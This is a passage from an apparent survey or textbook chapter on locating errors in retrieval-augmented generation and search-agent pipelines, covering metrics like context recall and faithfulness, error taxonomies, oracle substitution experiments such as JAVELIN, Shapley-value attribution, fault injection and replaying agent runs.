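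The two-week claim counts as faithful because a chunk supports it. Ru and colleagues added noise sensitivity to catch wrong claims like this one, and they report it separately for claims from relevant and irrelevant chunks. They also measure "self-knowledge", the share of claims in the reply that are correct but appear in no chunk. It is zero in the parental leave example, but it would be high in a system that often answers from memory, as system Z in the earlier table might.

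All these scores depend on a language model's judgment of what a text supports. Es and colleagues tested theirs on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. In comparisons of two answers, their faithfulness score agreed with human annotators 95% of the time. But this was an easy test, since only one of the two answers was written with access to the page. Their score for whether the retrieved text was free of irrelevant material agreed with the annotators only 70% of the time. They used GPT-3.5 as the judge, and current models would probably do better. These results don't show whether such scores also predict the quality of the final answer.

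### Sorting errors by stage

Two systems with the same context recall may need different repairs, so some researchers also classify the errors. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) list 16 types in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. Three arise when the system cuts documents into chunks, three in retrieval, two in reranking and eight in generation.

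One of their examples is a question about why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The document explained that "the country" faces the part of the Pacific where most typhoons form. The system had put this sentence in a different chunk from the name of the Philippines, and the retriever ranked it low. The remedy is to split the documents differently, for example with some overlap between chunks. Another question was which of two defendants had received the longer prison term. The retriever found the passages about both terms, but the reranker ranked one too low to reach the generator. Here a developer could pass on more chunks or train the reranker on similar documents. Both answers were wrong because the generator lacked a passage it needed, so a better generator would not have improved either one.

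Leung and colleagues also built a tool that sorts errors automatically. On one English test set, it assigned 239 of 832 errors to chunking, 262 to retrieval, 59 to reranking and 272 to generation. It classed only 34 as fabricated content, the error people usually worry about with language models. On another test set it found no chunking errors, because people had already divided the documents into self-contained paragraphs. The mix of errors thus depends on the documents as well as the system, so a developer can't assume that the mix reported in a published study will apply to their own system.

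Sorting errors is also useful at large companies, where different teams are responsible for different components. *Comprehensive Evaluation for a Large Scale Knowledge Graph Question Answering Service* (Potdar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes Chronos, Apple's evaluation system for a service that answers questions from a database of facts. Human graders mark the correct entity, relation and answer for each query. A program then compares these with the service's output and puts each error into one of seven categories.

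Three of the categories concern how the service interprets the query. It may not support the relation, may predict the wrong relation, or may pick the wrong entity. The query "Who won Paris", for example, could refer to a tennis tournament or a cycling race. The other four concern the database: a missing entity, a missing fact, an incorrect fact, or a query that fails to run. When someone asked for the date of the 2026 Oscars before the organisers had announced it, better language software could not have produced the answer. Unsupported relations go to product managers, wrong predictions to algorithm developers, and missing facts to the people who acquire data.

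Chronos calculates component scores in two ways. One assumes that all the earlier components were right, which shows how much room for improvement a component has. The other counts only the queries that the earlier components got right, much as Kwok did. Apple ran the evaluation on about 20,000 queries from three datasets. The precision of relation prediction, entity linking and answer prediction was 95% to 96% on the easiest dataset and 68%, 70% and 63%, respectively, on the hardest. Because every component had trouble with the hard queries, fixing only one component would probably not have been enough.

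This kind of evaluation takes a lot of human labor. Potdar and colleagues need graders to label the queries and experts to examine the errors, and they expect the method to be especially hard to apply to systems whose components are less clearly separated.

### A rule with two scores

A team without graders can try to locate errors from automatic scores. *ragR*, an R package, calculates context precision, context recall, faithfulness and answer relevance, which measures whether the reply addresses the question. *ragR* (2026) recommends reading these four scores together to tell retrieval failures from generation failures.

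Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, turn this into a rule for wrong answers that uses only two of the scores:

- If context recall is low, it is a retrieval failure, whatever the faithfulness.
- If context recall is adequate and faithfulness is low, it is a generation failure.
- If both are adequate, the reference answer or the judge is wrong, and a person should look at the case.

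Their example is an insurance assistant that wrongly says a policy covers damage from a burst water heater. If the clause excluding such damage never reached the model, the problem is in the documents, the chunks or the ranking. If the model received the clause but contradicted it, the problem is in the model or its instructions. A generator can't be expected to use a clause it never received, so the rule starts with recall, for the same reason Moldovan and colleagues looked for the earliest module that failed.

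The rule fails in some fairly ordinary cases. Suppose the retriever returns both the current parental leave policy, with 90 days, and an old one, with 60, and the chatbot answers "60 days". Context recall is 1, because the correct figure is in the chunks. Faithfulness is also 1, because the old policy supports the reply. The rule therefore points to a mistake in the reference answer or the judge, but both are right, and the generator made the error by choosing the outdated policy. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) notes that an answer can be faithful to retrieved text that is itself incorrect. Noise sensitivity would catch the error, since "60 days" is a wrong claim that appears in a chunk.

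Replies that stick to the retrieved text but don't answer the question cause the same problem. Leung and colleagues give the example of a system that was asked for the facts of a defendant's crime and instead correctly stated the verdict and the sentence. If the retrieved chunks included the facts of the crime, both scores would be high, and only a measure like answer relevance could reveal the fault.

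The rule can also misdiagnose errors on questions that the documents don't answer. One of Leung and colleagues' questions asked how much a company had raised in December 2018. The documents did not contain the figure, but the system replied that the company had raised nothing. The reference answer, "Unable to answer", contains no fact for the chunks to support, so context recall is either undefined or zero. If the software records a zero, the rule classifies the error as a retrieval failure, even though there was nothing to retrieve and the generator should have declined to answer.

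The rule also needs a cutoff for "adequate", and one wrong reply can contain several faults. In the worked example, context recall and faithfulness were both 0.75. With a cutoff of 0.8 for both scores, the rule indicates a retrieval failure. With a cutoff of 0.7, it suggests that the reference answer or the judge is wrong. If both scores share a cutoff, the rule never identifies the generator as the source of the error, although the generator made three of the four mistakes.

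Darapaneni and colleagues report that the rule identified the right cause in 91% of 600 wrong answers. It attributed 306 to retrieval and 260 to generation and left 34 undecided. But the cases were synthetic, and the researchers had planted the cause of each error. The result therefore shows that the rule can recover a known cause from the two scores in a simulation, but it is little evidence of how well the rule handles errors with mixed or unexpected causes.

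Real errors have proved harder to classify. Leung and colleagues tested their tool on 377 wrong answers for which human annotators had marked the earliest faulty stage. Much like the rule, the tool first checks whether the generator received enough of the evidence. It chose the same stage as the annotators, out of four, in 57.8% of cases, while always answering "retrieval" would have matched them in 43%.

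On the simpler question of whether the generator or an earlier stage was at fault, the published counts show that the tool's output matched the annotators' judgment in 76% of cases. Always naming an earlier stage would have done about as well, at 75%. The tool identified 62 of the 93 errors that the annotators had assigned to the generator, but it also blamed the generator for 60 errors that they had traced to an earlier stage. A developer who relied on the tool to decide when to work on the generator would have chosen the wrong component about half the time.

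## The case for changing one component and running the system again

Leung and colleagues checked their tool against human annotators, but the annotators had also used finished runs to judge which stage was at fault. Nobody tested whether repairing that stage would have changed the answer. An evaluator can test this by correcting the stage's output, running the later stages again and checking the new answer. People who favour this approach argue that scores show only what correlates with failure, and that finding the cause requires an intervention.

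*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared six search agents on BrowseComp-Plus and found a correlation of 0.99 between accuracy and recall, the share of relevant documents that an agent had retrieved after 25 searches. But a stronger language model may both write better queries and reason better about the results, so recall and accuracy could rise together even if the extra recall did little for accuracy.

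In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) raised recall by giving two agents 20 results per search instead of 5. The agents started each run with a wrong guess in the conversation. Recall of the documents containing the answer rose by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy ran from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 6, so a useful gain is still possible. The agents opened the pages with the answer no more often than they had with 5 results, which may be why the extra results helped so little.

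Counting failures can also mislead when the suspected cause is common in all runs, not only in failed ones. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, examined a safety benchmark in which malicious instructions reach an agent through an online service's response or through local material such as a file. Service responses carried the instructions in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but also in 84.6% of the benchmark's tasks, so the first figure is not evidence that service responses are especially dangerous. Similarly, a developer who finds that a rewriter drops a word in 70% of a system's failed runs learns little from this if it also drops one in 70% of the successful runs.

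### Perfect inputs for JAVELIN

In oracle substitution, evaluators replace a component's output with a hand-corrected "gold" version and measure how much the final-answer score rises. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used this method on the JAVELIN system after a 2005 contest in which it had to answer 200 English questions from Chinese documents.

JAVELIN had five modules. The question analyser picked out keywords and the expected type of answer, such as a person or a place. The translator put the keywords into Chinese, and the retriever used them to find documents. The extractor collected candidates of the expected type and scored them mainly by how close they were to the keywords in the text. The answer generator merged candidates that differed only in form, then ranked the resulting list. The contest's judges looked only at the top answer.

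In *Modular Approach to Error Analysis and Evaluation for Multilingual Question Answering*, Shima, Wang and colleagues first ran the system unaided. They then corrected the translations by hand and ran the later modules again. Next, they kept those translations and corrected the answer types. Finally, with both corrections in place, they bypassed the retriever and gave the extractor documents that contained the answers.

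| Gold inputs | Right document in the top 15 | Right answer among the top 100 candidates | Top answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 30.0% | 7.5% |
| Translations | 57.5% | 50.0% | 9.5% |
| Translations and answer types | 57.5% | 50.5% | 9.5% |
| Translations, answer types and documents | 100% (supplied) | 63.0% | 41.0% |

Gold translations nearly doubled the share of questions with a correct document but added only two points to the final score. Gold answer types added nothing, probably because the question analyser already got 86.5% of them right. Gold documents added 31.5 points.

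Shima and colleagues concluded that question analysis and retrieval were "already performing fairly well" and that extraction and answer generation had more room for improvement. Even with perfect documents, the extractor missed the right answer for 37% of the questions. The answer generator also had no way to remove bad candidates before ranking them. Lin, Shima and colleagues explain in *CMU JAVELIN System for NTCIR5 CLQA1* that the English version of JAVELIN had a validation step for this, but it relied on methods developed for English and the team had not yet adapted it.

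The jump to 41.0% can also be read as evidence that the retriever was causing errors, since only its output changed in that step. Even with gold translations, the retriever returned no correct document in its top 15 for 85 of the 200 questions, and it ranked a correct document first for only 44. The extractor therefore received many wrong documents and took wrong candidate answers from them.

The counts suggest that the wrong documents caused many of the errors. Gold documents raised the number of right top answers from 19 to 82, a gain of 63, but the number of questions with the right answer anywhere among the candidates rose only from 101 to 126. Unless some questions lost the right answer from their list, at least 38 of the newly correct questions already had it there. Some of these answers may already have been at the top, because the judges also required the accompanying document to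 support the answer. The number of top answers that were right but unsupported fell from 22 to 4 after the substitution.

The table also contains some evidence for the researchers' reading. With gold translations and answer types but the real retriever, the right answer was among the candidates for 50.5% of the questions. A perfect answer generator could therefore have reached up to 50.5% without better documents, more than the 41.0% achieved with perfect documents. Picking the right answer from up to 100 candidates is difficult, though, and Kwok's system managed it only 61% of the time with about 120. Either a better retriever or a better answer generator would have removed many wrong candidates, but the experiment does not show which would have been easier to build.

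Gold inputs can also be better than anything a real component could produce. Lin and colleagues asked a human translator to translate the keywords without seeing the official translations of the questions, and only 85.5% of the translations matched the gold version. Gold inputs do not always improve the final score. In the English-to-Japanese version of the test, gold translations raised the share of questions with a correct document from 44.5% to 67.0%, but the final score fell from 10.0% to 9.5%, a loss of one question.

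### What a perfect search is worth

The same method could reveal the differences between systems X, Y and Z in the earlier table, which all answer 60% of their questions correctly. An evaluator would give each system's generator the right passages for every question. The table's scores for perfect search are based on the assumption that *a*, the accuracy when search succeeds, would stay the same.

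However, the questions on which search fails may be harder to answer even with the evidence. They may use unusual wording, for example, or need facts from several documents. Let a′ be the generator's accuracy on these questions once it has the right passages. If nothing changes on the other questions, then

gain = (1 − r)(a′ − b)

The gain is the share of questions on which search failed, multiplied by the improvement on those questions. The table compares the gain if a′ equals a with the gain if a′ is only 0.5.

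| System | r | b | Gain if a′ = a | Gain if a′ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 | 0.15 | 30 points | 14 points |
| Y | 0.90 | 0.15 | 5 points | 3.5 points |
| Z | 0.50 | 0.40 | 20 points | 5 points |

Better search remains the most valuable repair for X, but its value for Z falls by three quarters. An evaluator can't calculate a′ from the logs of ordinary runs, because the generator never received the right passages for these questions in those runs. The evaluator has to supply the passages and run the generator again.

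The results for JAVELIN suggest that an extractor can be much less accurate on questions where the retriever originally failed than on those where it succeeded. With gold translations and answer types, the retriever found a right document for 115 questions, and the extractor had the right answer among its candidates for 101, or about 88% as many. At that rate, the extractor would have found the right answer for 88% of all 200 questions when given perfect documents, but it did so for only 63%. If its results on the original 115 questions stayed the same, it found the right answer for only 25 of the other 85, or 29%.

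Hua, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Tessera*, tested a RAG system that answered questions from Wikipedia. For 715 questions, one stored chunk contained all the evidence but was not among the three chunks that the generator received. The researchers kept the first two chunks and replaced the third with the one containing the evidence. Accuracy on these questions rose from 49.1% to 78.5%, with 226 questions going from wrong to right and 16 from right to wrong. As a control, they replaced the third chunk with another from the same page, and accuracy changed by only 2.1 points, so the gain came from the evidence itself rather than from more text on the topic.

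These 715 questions were 9.7% of those the researchers had traced. By the formula, always delivering the missing chunk would raise accuracy across all traced questions by 0.097 × 29.4, or about 2.9 points. A fault that affects few questions can thus greatly reduce accuracy on them but have little effect on the overall score.

Gold passages may also help on questions where search succeeded, because they replace the irrelevant passages that came with the evidence. *MERRIN* (2026), a benchmark of questions that require both text and other media, separates this effect from that of supplying missing evidence. An agent using ordinary web search scored 40.1%. The score rose to 43.4% when the researchers added the right sources to every set of search results, to 45.5% when the agent received only the right sources, and to 47.7% with perfect evidence. Most of these figures have margins of two to four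 points, so the size of each step is uncertain. But more than half of the answers were still wrong with perfect evidence, so better search alone could not have fixed most of the errors.

In other systems, search is the main problem. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources*, built a system that answers questions from a simulated retailer's database tables and customer messages. They gave it one kind of gold input at a time. On the hardest text questions, it scored 22% unaided, 27% with the correct sources specified, 25% with a gold plan, 43% with gold intermediate answers and 97% with gold evidence. They concluded that reading evidence and writing answers were not the bottleneck, the opposite of what the JAVELIN team had found.

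However, the 97% reflects more than better search, because a system that receives all its evidence also no longer needs to choose sources, make a plan or carry results from one step to the next. Some gold inputs also made the system worse. On text questions of medium difficulty, the gold plan lowered the score from 40% to 33%, possibly because the rest of the system carried out the system's own plans better than a supplied plan, even a correct one.

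### When repairs depend on each other

Suppose a system finds the evidence for 25% of its questions. It answers correctly 55% of the time with the evidence and 35% of the time without it, so its overall score is 40%. A perfect retriever alone would raise the score to 55%. A reader that is right 95% of the time with the evidence would, on its own, raise the score from 40% to 50%. Both changes together would raise it to 95%.

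The credit each repair gets depends on which comes first.

| Order | Gain from the retriever | Gain from the reader | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever, then reader | 55 − 40 = 15 points | 95 − 55 = 40 points | 55 points |
| Reader, then retriever | 95 − 50 = 45 points | 50 − 40 = 10 points | 55 points |
| Average | 30 points | 25 points | 55 points |

The better reader improves accuracy by 40 points on questions with evidence. The old retriever finds evidence for only a quarter of the questions, so replacing the reader alone raises the score by 10 points. Switching to the perfect retriever alone raises it by 15. Making both changes raises it by 55 points, 30 more than the separate gains combined, because the better reader then has evidence for every question.

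Bank forecasters face the same problem when they replace the inputs to a model one after another to explain why its forecast changed. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) recommends the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and averages each input's contribution over all possible orders. The credits no longer depend on an arbitrary choice of order, and they still add up to the full change. For n components, the credit for component i is

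Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

S is a set of components the developer has already repaired, |S| is the size of that set, and v(S) is the final-answer score after those repairs. The sum covers every set S that does not include i. With two components, each order of repair has a weight of one half, which gives the 30 and 25 points in the table.

The calculation needs a score for every combination of repairs. JAVELIN's three gold inputs can be combined in eight ways, and the researchers' table covers four of them, adding one gold input at a time in a single order. The 31.5-point gain from gold documents was therefore measured after the other two repairs, and the table doesn't show what gold documents would have added on their own.

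Averaging over every order also has a drawback. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025), a paper on valuing contributions to AI pipelines, argues that the ordinary Shapley value can assess a contribution in situations that never arise in the real pipeline. In half of the possible orders for JAVELIN, the evaluator would supply perfect documents before correcting the translations, but a real retriever would hardly ever find perfect documents from faulty translations.

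The Shapley value is also the wrong number for choosing the next repair. In the example, a developer who can make only one repair should compare the separate gains of 15 and 10 points and repair the retriever. The Shapley values of 30 and 25 points are more useful for dividing credit afterwards, for instance between two teams.

### Intervening in an agent's search

In a simple pipeline, an evaluator can save the retriever's output, correct it and run the generator again. In an agent, a better search result can change every later query, and reordering the results of a finished run would not show those changes. *CoSearch* (2026) therefore reorders results while the agent is running. Whenever a search retrieves documents that contain the right answer, the researchers move them to the top of the results before the agent continues.

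Pagadala and colleagues tested two agents, one based on the language model Qwen3.5 and the other on Nemotron, with about 25 questions each. They intervened at two points. In one test, they put the page with the answer at the top of the first search results. The agents opened a source with the decisive evidence in only 36% to 46% of these runs. Accuracy was 22 points higher than with unaided search for Qwen3.5 and 10 points higher for Nemotron, although the gain for Nemotron could be due to chance.

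In the other test, they put the decisive passage directly into the agent's instructions. Accuracy was 51 points higher for Qwen3.5 and 22 points higher for Nemotron than when they inserted a neutral passage in the same place. Nemotron still answered correctly in only 21 of 51 runs. In 19 runs, it kept searching until it reached its 20-round limit and returned no answer. It had answered correctly 89% of the time when given the same passages without a search tool. Its main problem in these runs was therefore failing to finish the task, which neither a retrieval score nor a reading test would have shown.

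In fault injection, the evaluator deliberately corrupts one input or output and observes the effect. In a separate experiment without search, Pagadala and colleagues gave four models passages containing the answer, then repeated the test with the model's own earlier wrong answer, stated confidently, in the conversation. Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73% to 57%, while the other three models lost two points or less. The passages were the same in both conditions, so the wrong answer probably caused Nemotron's drop.

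Evaluators can corrupt the documents or data too. Choi and colleagues added errors such as typos, missing names and inconsistent date formats to a quarter of their retailer's records. Their system's score on 200 questions fell from 41% to 23%, mainly because it looked for exact matches to the corrupted names and categories. Such a test measures how much harm a fault does when it occurs. To estimate the fault's effect in daily use, a developer would also need to know how often it occurs. Some researchers also inject errors to build benchmarks in which they know the faulty step in advance.

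### Replaying a failed run

A developer whose agent has failed may not know which step to correct. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, presents a tool that restarts a recorded run from any chosen step. It offers five kinds of intervention:

- Let the same model choose its action at that step again.
- Force a particular action.
- Replace the result that a tool returned.
- Edit the conversation up to that point.
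- Use a different model from that step onwards.

Replacing a poor search result with the right passage is called oracle substitution, and replacing a good one with a misleading passage is called fault injection. Because a language model may act differently each time, the tool runs the agent many times from the point of each intervention. It then compares the share of bad outcomes with the original result and gives a confidence interval for the difference.

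A developer can let the model choose again at a step without knowing the correct answer for that step, but the results need careful interpretation. Suppose an agent writes a query, opens an outdated policy, notes the figure for parental leave and wrongly tells an employee that it is 60 days. A developer restarts the run 20 times from each step, with the following invented results.

| Restarted from | Right answers in 20 runs |
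|---|---|
| Writing the query | 11 |
| Choosing a page to open | 12 |
| Noting the figure | 0 |
| Writing the answer | 0 |

Restarting from the query seems to help almost as much as restarting from the choice of page. But the query may have been fine, since a restart from there also gives the agent another chance to choose the right page. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which choosing again still has a clear effect. Here that step is the choice of page, because the agent never recovers after that.

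This method finds the decision that settled the outcome, but that decision may not be a mistake. If the search results listed both policies without dates, opening the old one was a reasonable guess, and the fault was in what the search step returned. The developer could test this by adding the dates to the search results and running the agent again.

Testing steps separately also assigns too much responsibility when two steps cause a failure together. Suppose the answer is wrong only if the agent opens the old policy and later skips a check of its date. Changing either step alone corrects the answer, so each appears fully responsible, and the two effects add up to about twice the actual effect. Shah uses Shapley values to divide the responsibility between steps. In an artificial test with two equally responsible steps and one irrelevant step, the tool gave them 0.44, 0.45 and about zero.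 The total was 0.909, close to the correct value of 0.91.

The evidence for the tool comes from artificial models of this kind, in which Shah already knew the cause. Its demonstrations use simulated tools, which avoids having to undo real actions, such as refunds. The method can also require many runs. The agents Liu and colleagues tested typically made 14 to 33 searches per question, so restarting 20 times from each search would take 280 to 660 partial runs to examine a single failure.

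### Checking that the replay is faithful

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want a stricter standard for claims that something in an agent's history caused it to fail. Researchers would have to restore the agent's situation at the relevant moment, change only the suspected part of the history, and let the agent continue, or use a less demanding method that others have validated against such experiments. An explanation based on reading the transcript would not be enough, whether a person or a language model wrote it.

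They distinguish four kinds of change to the history:

- Repair the errors in it, to see whether the agent then succeeds.
- Keep the words but change their apparent source, for instance from the agent itself to a tool.
- Replace the history with harmless text of the same length, to see whether length alone is the problem.
- Insert an error that was not there before.

Changing only the conversation history can leave it inconsistent with the agent's other records. Suppose an agent misread the policy and wrote "60 days" in both its conversation and a notes file. If the researcher corrects only the conversation, the two will contradict each other, which would not have happened if the agent had read the policy correctly. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the researcher has to correct both or restart the run from before the mistake.

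The restored situation must also match the original, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that a common check for this can miss differences. They saved snapshots of a simulated environment at 24 points and used hashes (digital fingerprints of the saved data) to confirm that the restored copies were identical. A fixed script then continued from each copy, with no language model involved. The restored run differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when the environment's tools failed at random 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when they failed 20% of the time.

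The snapshots did not include the environment's position in its stream of random numbers. The original run was partway through the stream, while the restored copies started from the beginning, so tools failed at different moments in the copies than in the original. Once the researchers saved and restored the position as well, all 24 continuations matched the original.

Comparing the copies with one another would not have exposed the error, because all five copies of each snapshot started from the same wrong position and agreed in all 24 cases. Checking the final results would not have helped either, since the script retried failed tools until they worked and every run received the same grade as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test whether such differences would change a language model's behaviour. But a model might well respond to a failed search by trying a different query, and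 the replay could then lead to a different answer for reasons unrelated to the researcher's intervention.

Exact replay may be impossible when a company hosts the model on its own servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to one such model with the same random seed, and none of the four pairs of responses they could compare matched. With a model they ran themselves, all 34 responses matched. For a hosted model, researchers therefore need to run the agent many times with both the original history and the changed one. If the agent succeeds in half of the runs with the original history, a success after the change is weak evidence that the change fixed anything.

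## Does a right answer show that the components worked?

Developers usually read a trace because an answer was wrong, so they tend to miss faults in runs that produced a right answer. Naveed and colleagues counted these faults by labelling every stage of every run, whether or not the final answer was right.

### Faults in 1,500 ordinary runs

The study ran 300 test questions through each of its five RAG pipelines, for a total of 1,500 runs. A third of the questions came from DragonBall, a dataset with artificially generated documents on finance, law and medicine. The rest were real Google and Bing searches, paired with Wikipedia articles and web passages.

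There were too many runs to label by hand, so two LLM judges, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, labelled them. Each judge was given the question, the reference answer and the full trace, with the chunks that contained the evidence marked. It recorded findings, such as which pieces of needed information the retriever had returned, and fixed rules turned the findings into labels. A third model settled the 367 runs on which the judges disagreed, and no person checked the test labels.

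| | At least one faulty stage | No faulty stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 202 | 941 | 1,143 |
| Wrong answer | 349 | 8 | 357 |

A stage was faulty in 551 runs (37%), and more than a third of those runs still gave the right answer. Even so, a right answer is fairly good evidence that the stages worked, since 82% of runs with right answers had no fault, compared with 63% of all runs.

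Of the 357 wrong answers, 252 (71%) came from runs with a fault before the generator, but nobody tested whether fixing that fault would have changed the answer.

The published counts also show where the hidden faults were. The stages before the generator had 341 faults, so at most 341 runs had an early fault. Since 252 of those runs gave wrong answers, at most 89 gave right ones. At least 113 of the 202 right answers therefore came from runs with a fault only in the generator. Runs with an early fault gave right answers at most 26% of the time, while runs with only a generator fault did so more than half the time.

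Some of those generator faults may be trivial, because a right answer counts as faulty if the generator adds a claim that the chunks don't support. In the separate runs used for development, Naveed and colleagues reviewed 64 right answers that the judges had marked as faulty only for unsupported statements. They corrected 19 of the labels, because some of the statements were harmless elaborations, common knowledge or cautious inferences. They did not revise the test labels in this way, so the figure of 202 is probably somewhat too high by that standard.

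They also injected faults into running pipelines, using questions that the pipelines had originally handled without a fault. Of the 480 runs, 158 showed no fault at the targeted stage. Most of these were attempts to confuse the generator by surrounding the evidence with passages about similar people or things, and such attempts usually failed. The judges confirmed a fault in the other 322 runs, but 194 of those runs (60%) still gave the right answer.

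| Stage | Injected change | Runs with a confirmed fault | Wrong answers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter | adds a wrong year | 43 | 7 |
| Rewriter | replaces a name with a similar one | 16 | 10 |
| Rewriter | drops a date or qualifier | 1 | 0 |
| Embedder | misspells the key name | 74 | 3 |
| Embedder | cuts off the second half of the query | 76 | 16 |
| Retriever | leaves out the chunks with the evidence | 50 | 49 |
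| Reranker | ranks evidence too low to reach the generator | 29 | 26 |
| Generator | receives the evidence among similar passages | 33 | 17 |

The 60% figure depends on the mix of injected changes, and the researchers deliberately favoured runs with a confirmed fault when choosing the 480. The differences between rows are more informative. A misspelled name rarely mattered, probably because the search still found the right chunks. Missing evidence almost always led to a wrong answer, which suggests that the models either didn't know the facts or declined to answer without support.

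### How an answer survives a fault

The generator may answer correctly from memory, as it did when the retriever missed the definition of GDPR. Memory can also fill a single gap in a longer chain of reasoning. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people check language models' reasoning, step by step, against the passages the models had received. For one question, the model had to name the main international airport in the city where Daniel Majstorović's team has its headquarters. The passages included the name of his first club, IF Brommapojkarna, but not its location. The model added from memory that Bromma is a district of Stockholm, and correctly answered Stockholm Arlanda. The annotators marked that step as unfaithful to the passages, although one passage did contain a description of another club as a "Stockholm rival".

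*Sufficient Context* (2024) provides a way to count answers that go beyond the evidence. A language model reads the question and passages and judges whether they are sufficient to infer the answer. A language model also classifies each response as correct, abstaining or hallucinated. If the passages are insufficient but the response is correct, the generator must have used something else, such as its memory or a guess. Because this check does not depend on marked passages, it can separate answers drawn from memory and answers based on unmarked evidence. The quantity b in the earlier accuracy formula combines the two.

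Multi-hop questions can also have shortcuts. HotpotQA, a dataset from 2018, contains questions meant to require two Wikipedia paragraphs. One asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a nature reserve was established to protect. A system is meant to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from another that people used to call the bonobo the "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs supplied with the question describes an animal, so a system can find the answer there without knowing anything about the reserve. A correct answer therefore would not show whether a retriever had found the paragraph about the reserve.

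*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that read each paragraph separately and could not combine them. It reached an F1 of 67, within three points of the best systems of the time. On questions that linked two paragraphs, people's F1 was 87 with all ten paragraphs and 82 when the researchers withheld one of the two they supposedly needed. In a sample of 100 such questions, only 27 required both steps. Another 35 had a shortcut because the other paragraphs were weak distractors, and 26 contained redundant clues.

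The single-paragraph model did much worse when it had to search all of Wikipedia, with an F1 of about 38, partly because the search failed to find the right paragraphs. When the researchers added the right ones to 500 retrieved paragraphs, F1 rose from 39 to 53, so some shortcuts still worked even among hundreds of irrelevant paragraphs.

In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) tried to build a dataset without questions that can be answered by shortcuts. They reasoned that a model with a probability p of getting each step right will complete all k steps with a probability of at most p^k. If p is 0.8, that is 64% for two steps and 41% for four. A shortcut straight to the last step is no less likely to work when the question has more steps, so questions with many steps can reward models that skip the earlier ones.

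They made each question by joining simpler ones. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" became "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" Before joining two questions, they removed the linking name (here, Sam Nujoma) from the later one and discarded that question if a trained model could still answer it from the passages. They also discarded opening questions that a model could answer without any passage. They kept only 26.5% of the later questions. On the finished dataset, a model limited to one paragraph scored about 30 F1 points lower than on earlier datasets.

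Some shortcuts remained in the finished dataset. When Trivedi and colleagues repeated the filtering with models trained on it, 21% of the later questions failed. They therefore made a harder version, in which each question appears twice, once with adequate passages and once with the answer to one step missing. A system gets credit for a pair only if it identifies which set of passages is adequate. A system that relies on a shortcut is likely to miss the difference, so this test can expose hidden faults without anyone inspecting the components.

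A later step may also correct an earlier mistake. In another example from Pham and colleagues, a model had to criticise an argument that Wilton had committed fraud by selling a bicycle with defective brakes. The stated principle applied only to sellers who knew of the defect. The model first classed Wilton's case as fitting the principle, then identified that he had known very little about the bicycle's condition, and chose the right answer.

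Finally, two errors can cancel. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) describes a physics solution in which a model put the same wrong factor, equal to 1 or −1, into two quantities. The factor squared to 1 in the final expression, so the result was right. Similarly, a chatbot that converts two companies' revenues at the same wrong exchange rate will still correctly name the larger company.

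### Why two studies of reasoning seem to disagree

A system can reach a right answer despite a faulty step, but the fault may not undermine the argument for the answer. Pham and colleagues found that 49.5% of the traces with at least one unfaithful step still ended in a correct answer. Yeadon and colleagues found 24 solutions that had a right answer and an error in the reasoning, but the argument for the answer failed in substance in only two of them.

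These figures measure different things. The first is the share of flawed traces that ended in a right answer. The comparable share is 22% in the physics study, where 24 of the 107 solutions containing an error had the right answer, and 37% in the runs by Naveed and colleagues. The figure of two out of 24 describes how serious the errors behind right answers were, which Pham and colleagues did not measure.

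The definitions of an error differ too. Pham and colleagues call a step faithful only if the supplied passages support every claim in it, or if it follows logically from them. Yeadon and colleagues look for the first false statement about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier reasoning, so a plausible claim without support does not count as an error. Their questions came without passages, but their rule can be applied to questions that have them, as in this table.

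| On the way to a right answer, the model... | Error for Pham and colleagues? | Error for Yeadon and colleagues? | Does the supporting argument fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| adds a true fact that is not in the passages | Yes | No | No |
| makes a false claim and later corrects it | Yes | Yes | No |
| makes a false side remark | Yes | Yes | No |
| repeats a false statement from a passage | No | Yes | Only if the answer depends on it |
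| relies on a false claim and is right by luck | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of the 24 errors in the physics solutions belong in the middle rows. Eight were in exploratory work or were later repaired, seven were in side claims, and seven were calculation errors that did not change the result. The other two were serious. One was in a solution to a question about how a mute on a violin's bridge changes a resonance frequency. The model correctly answered that the frequency goes down, but its argument was about a fall in amplitude.

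The treatment of true outside facts probably explains only part of the gap. When Pham and colleagues had a language model describe the errors in the document questions, 7.7% of the critiques concerned outside knowledge and 21.8% concerned invented facts. The selection of traces also mattered. LLM judges had disagreed on all 437 test traces, so 49.5% is not an estimate for ordinary use. Most of the traces came from fairly small models, whereas the physics solutions came from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The physics questions were also very hard, and a false step may be more likely to ruin the result on such questions.

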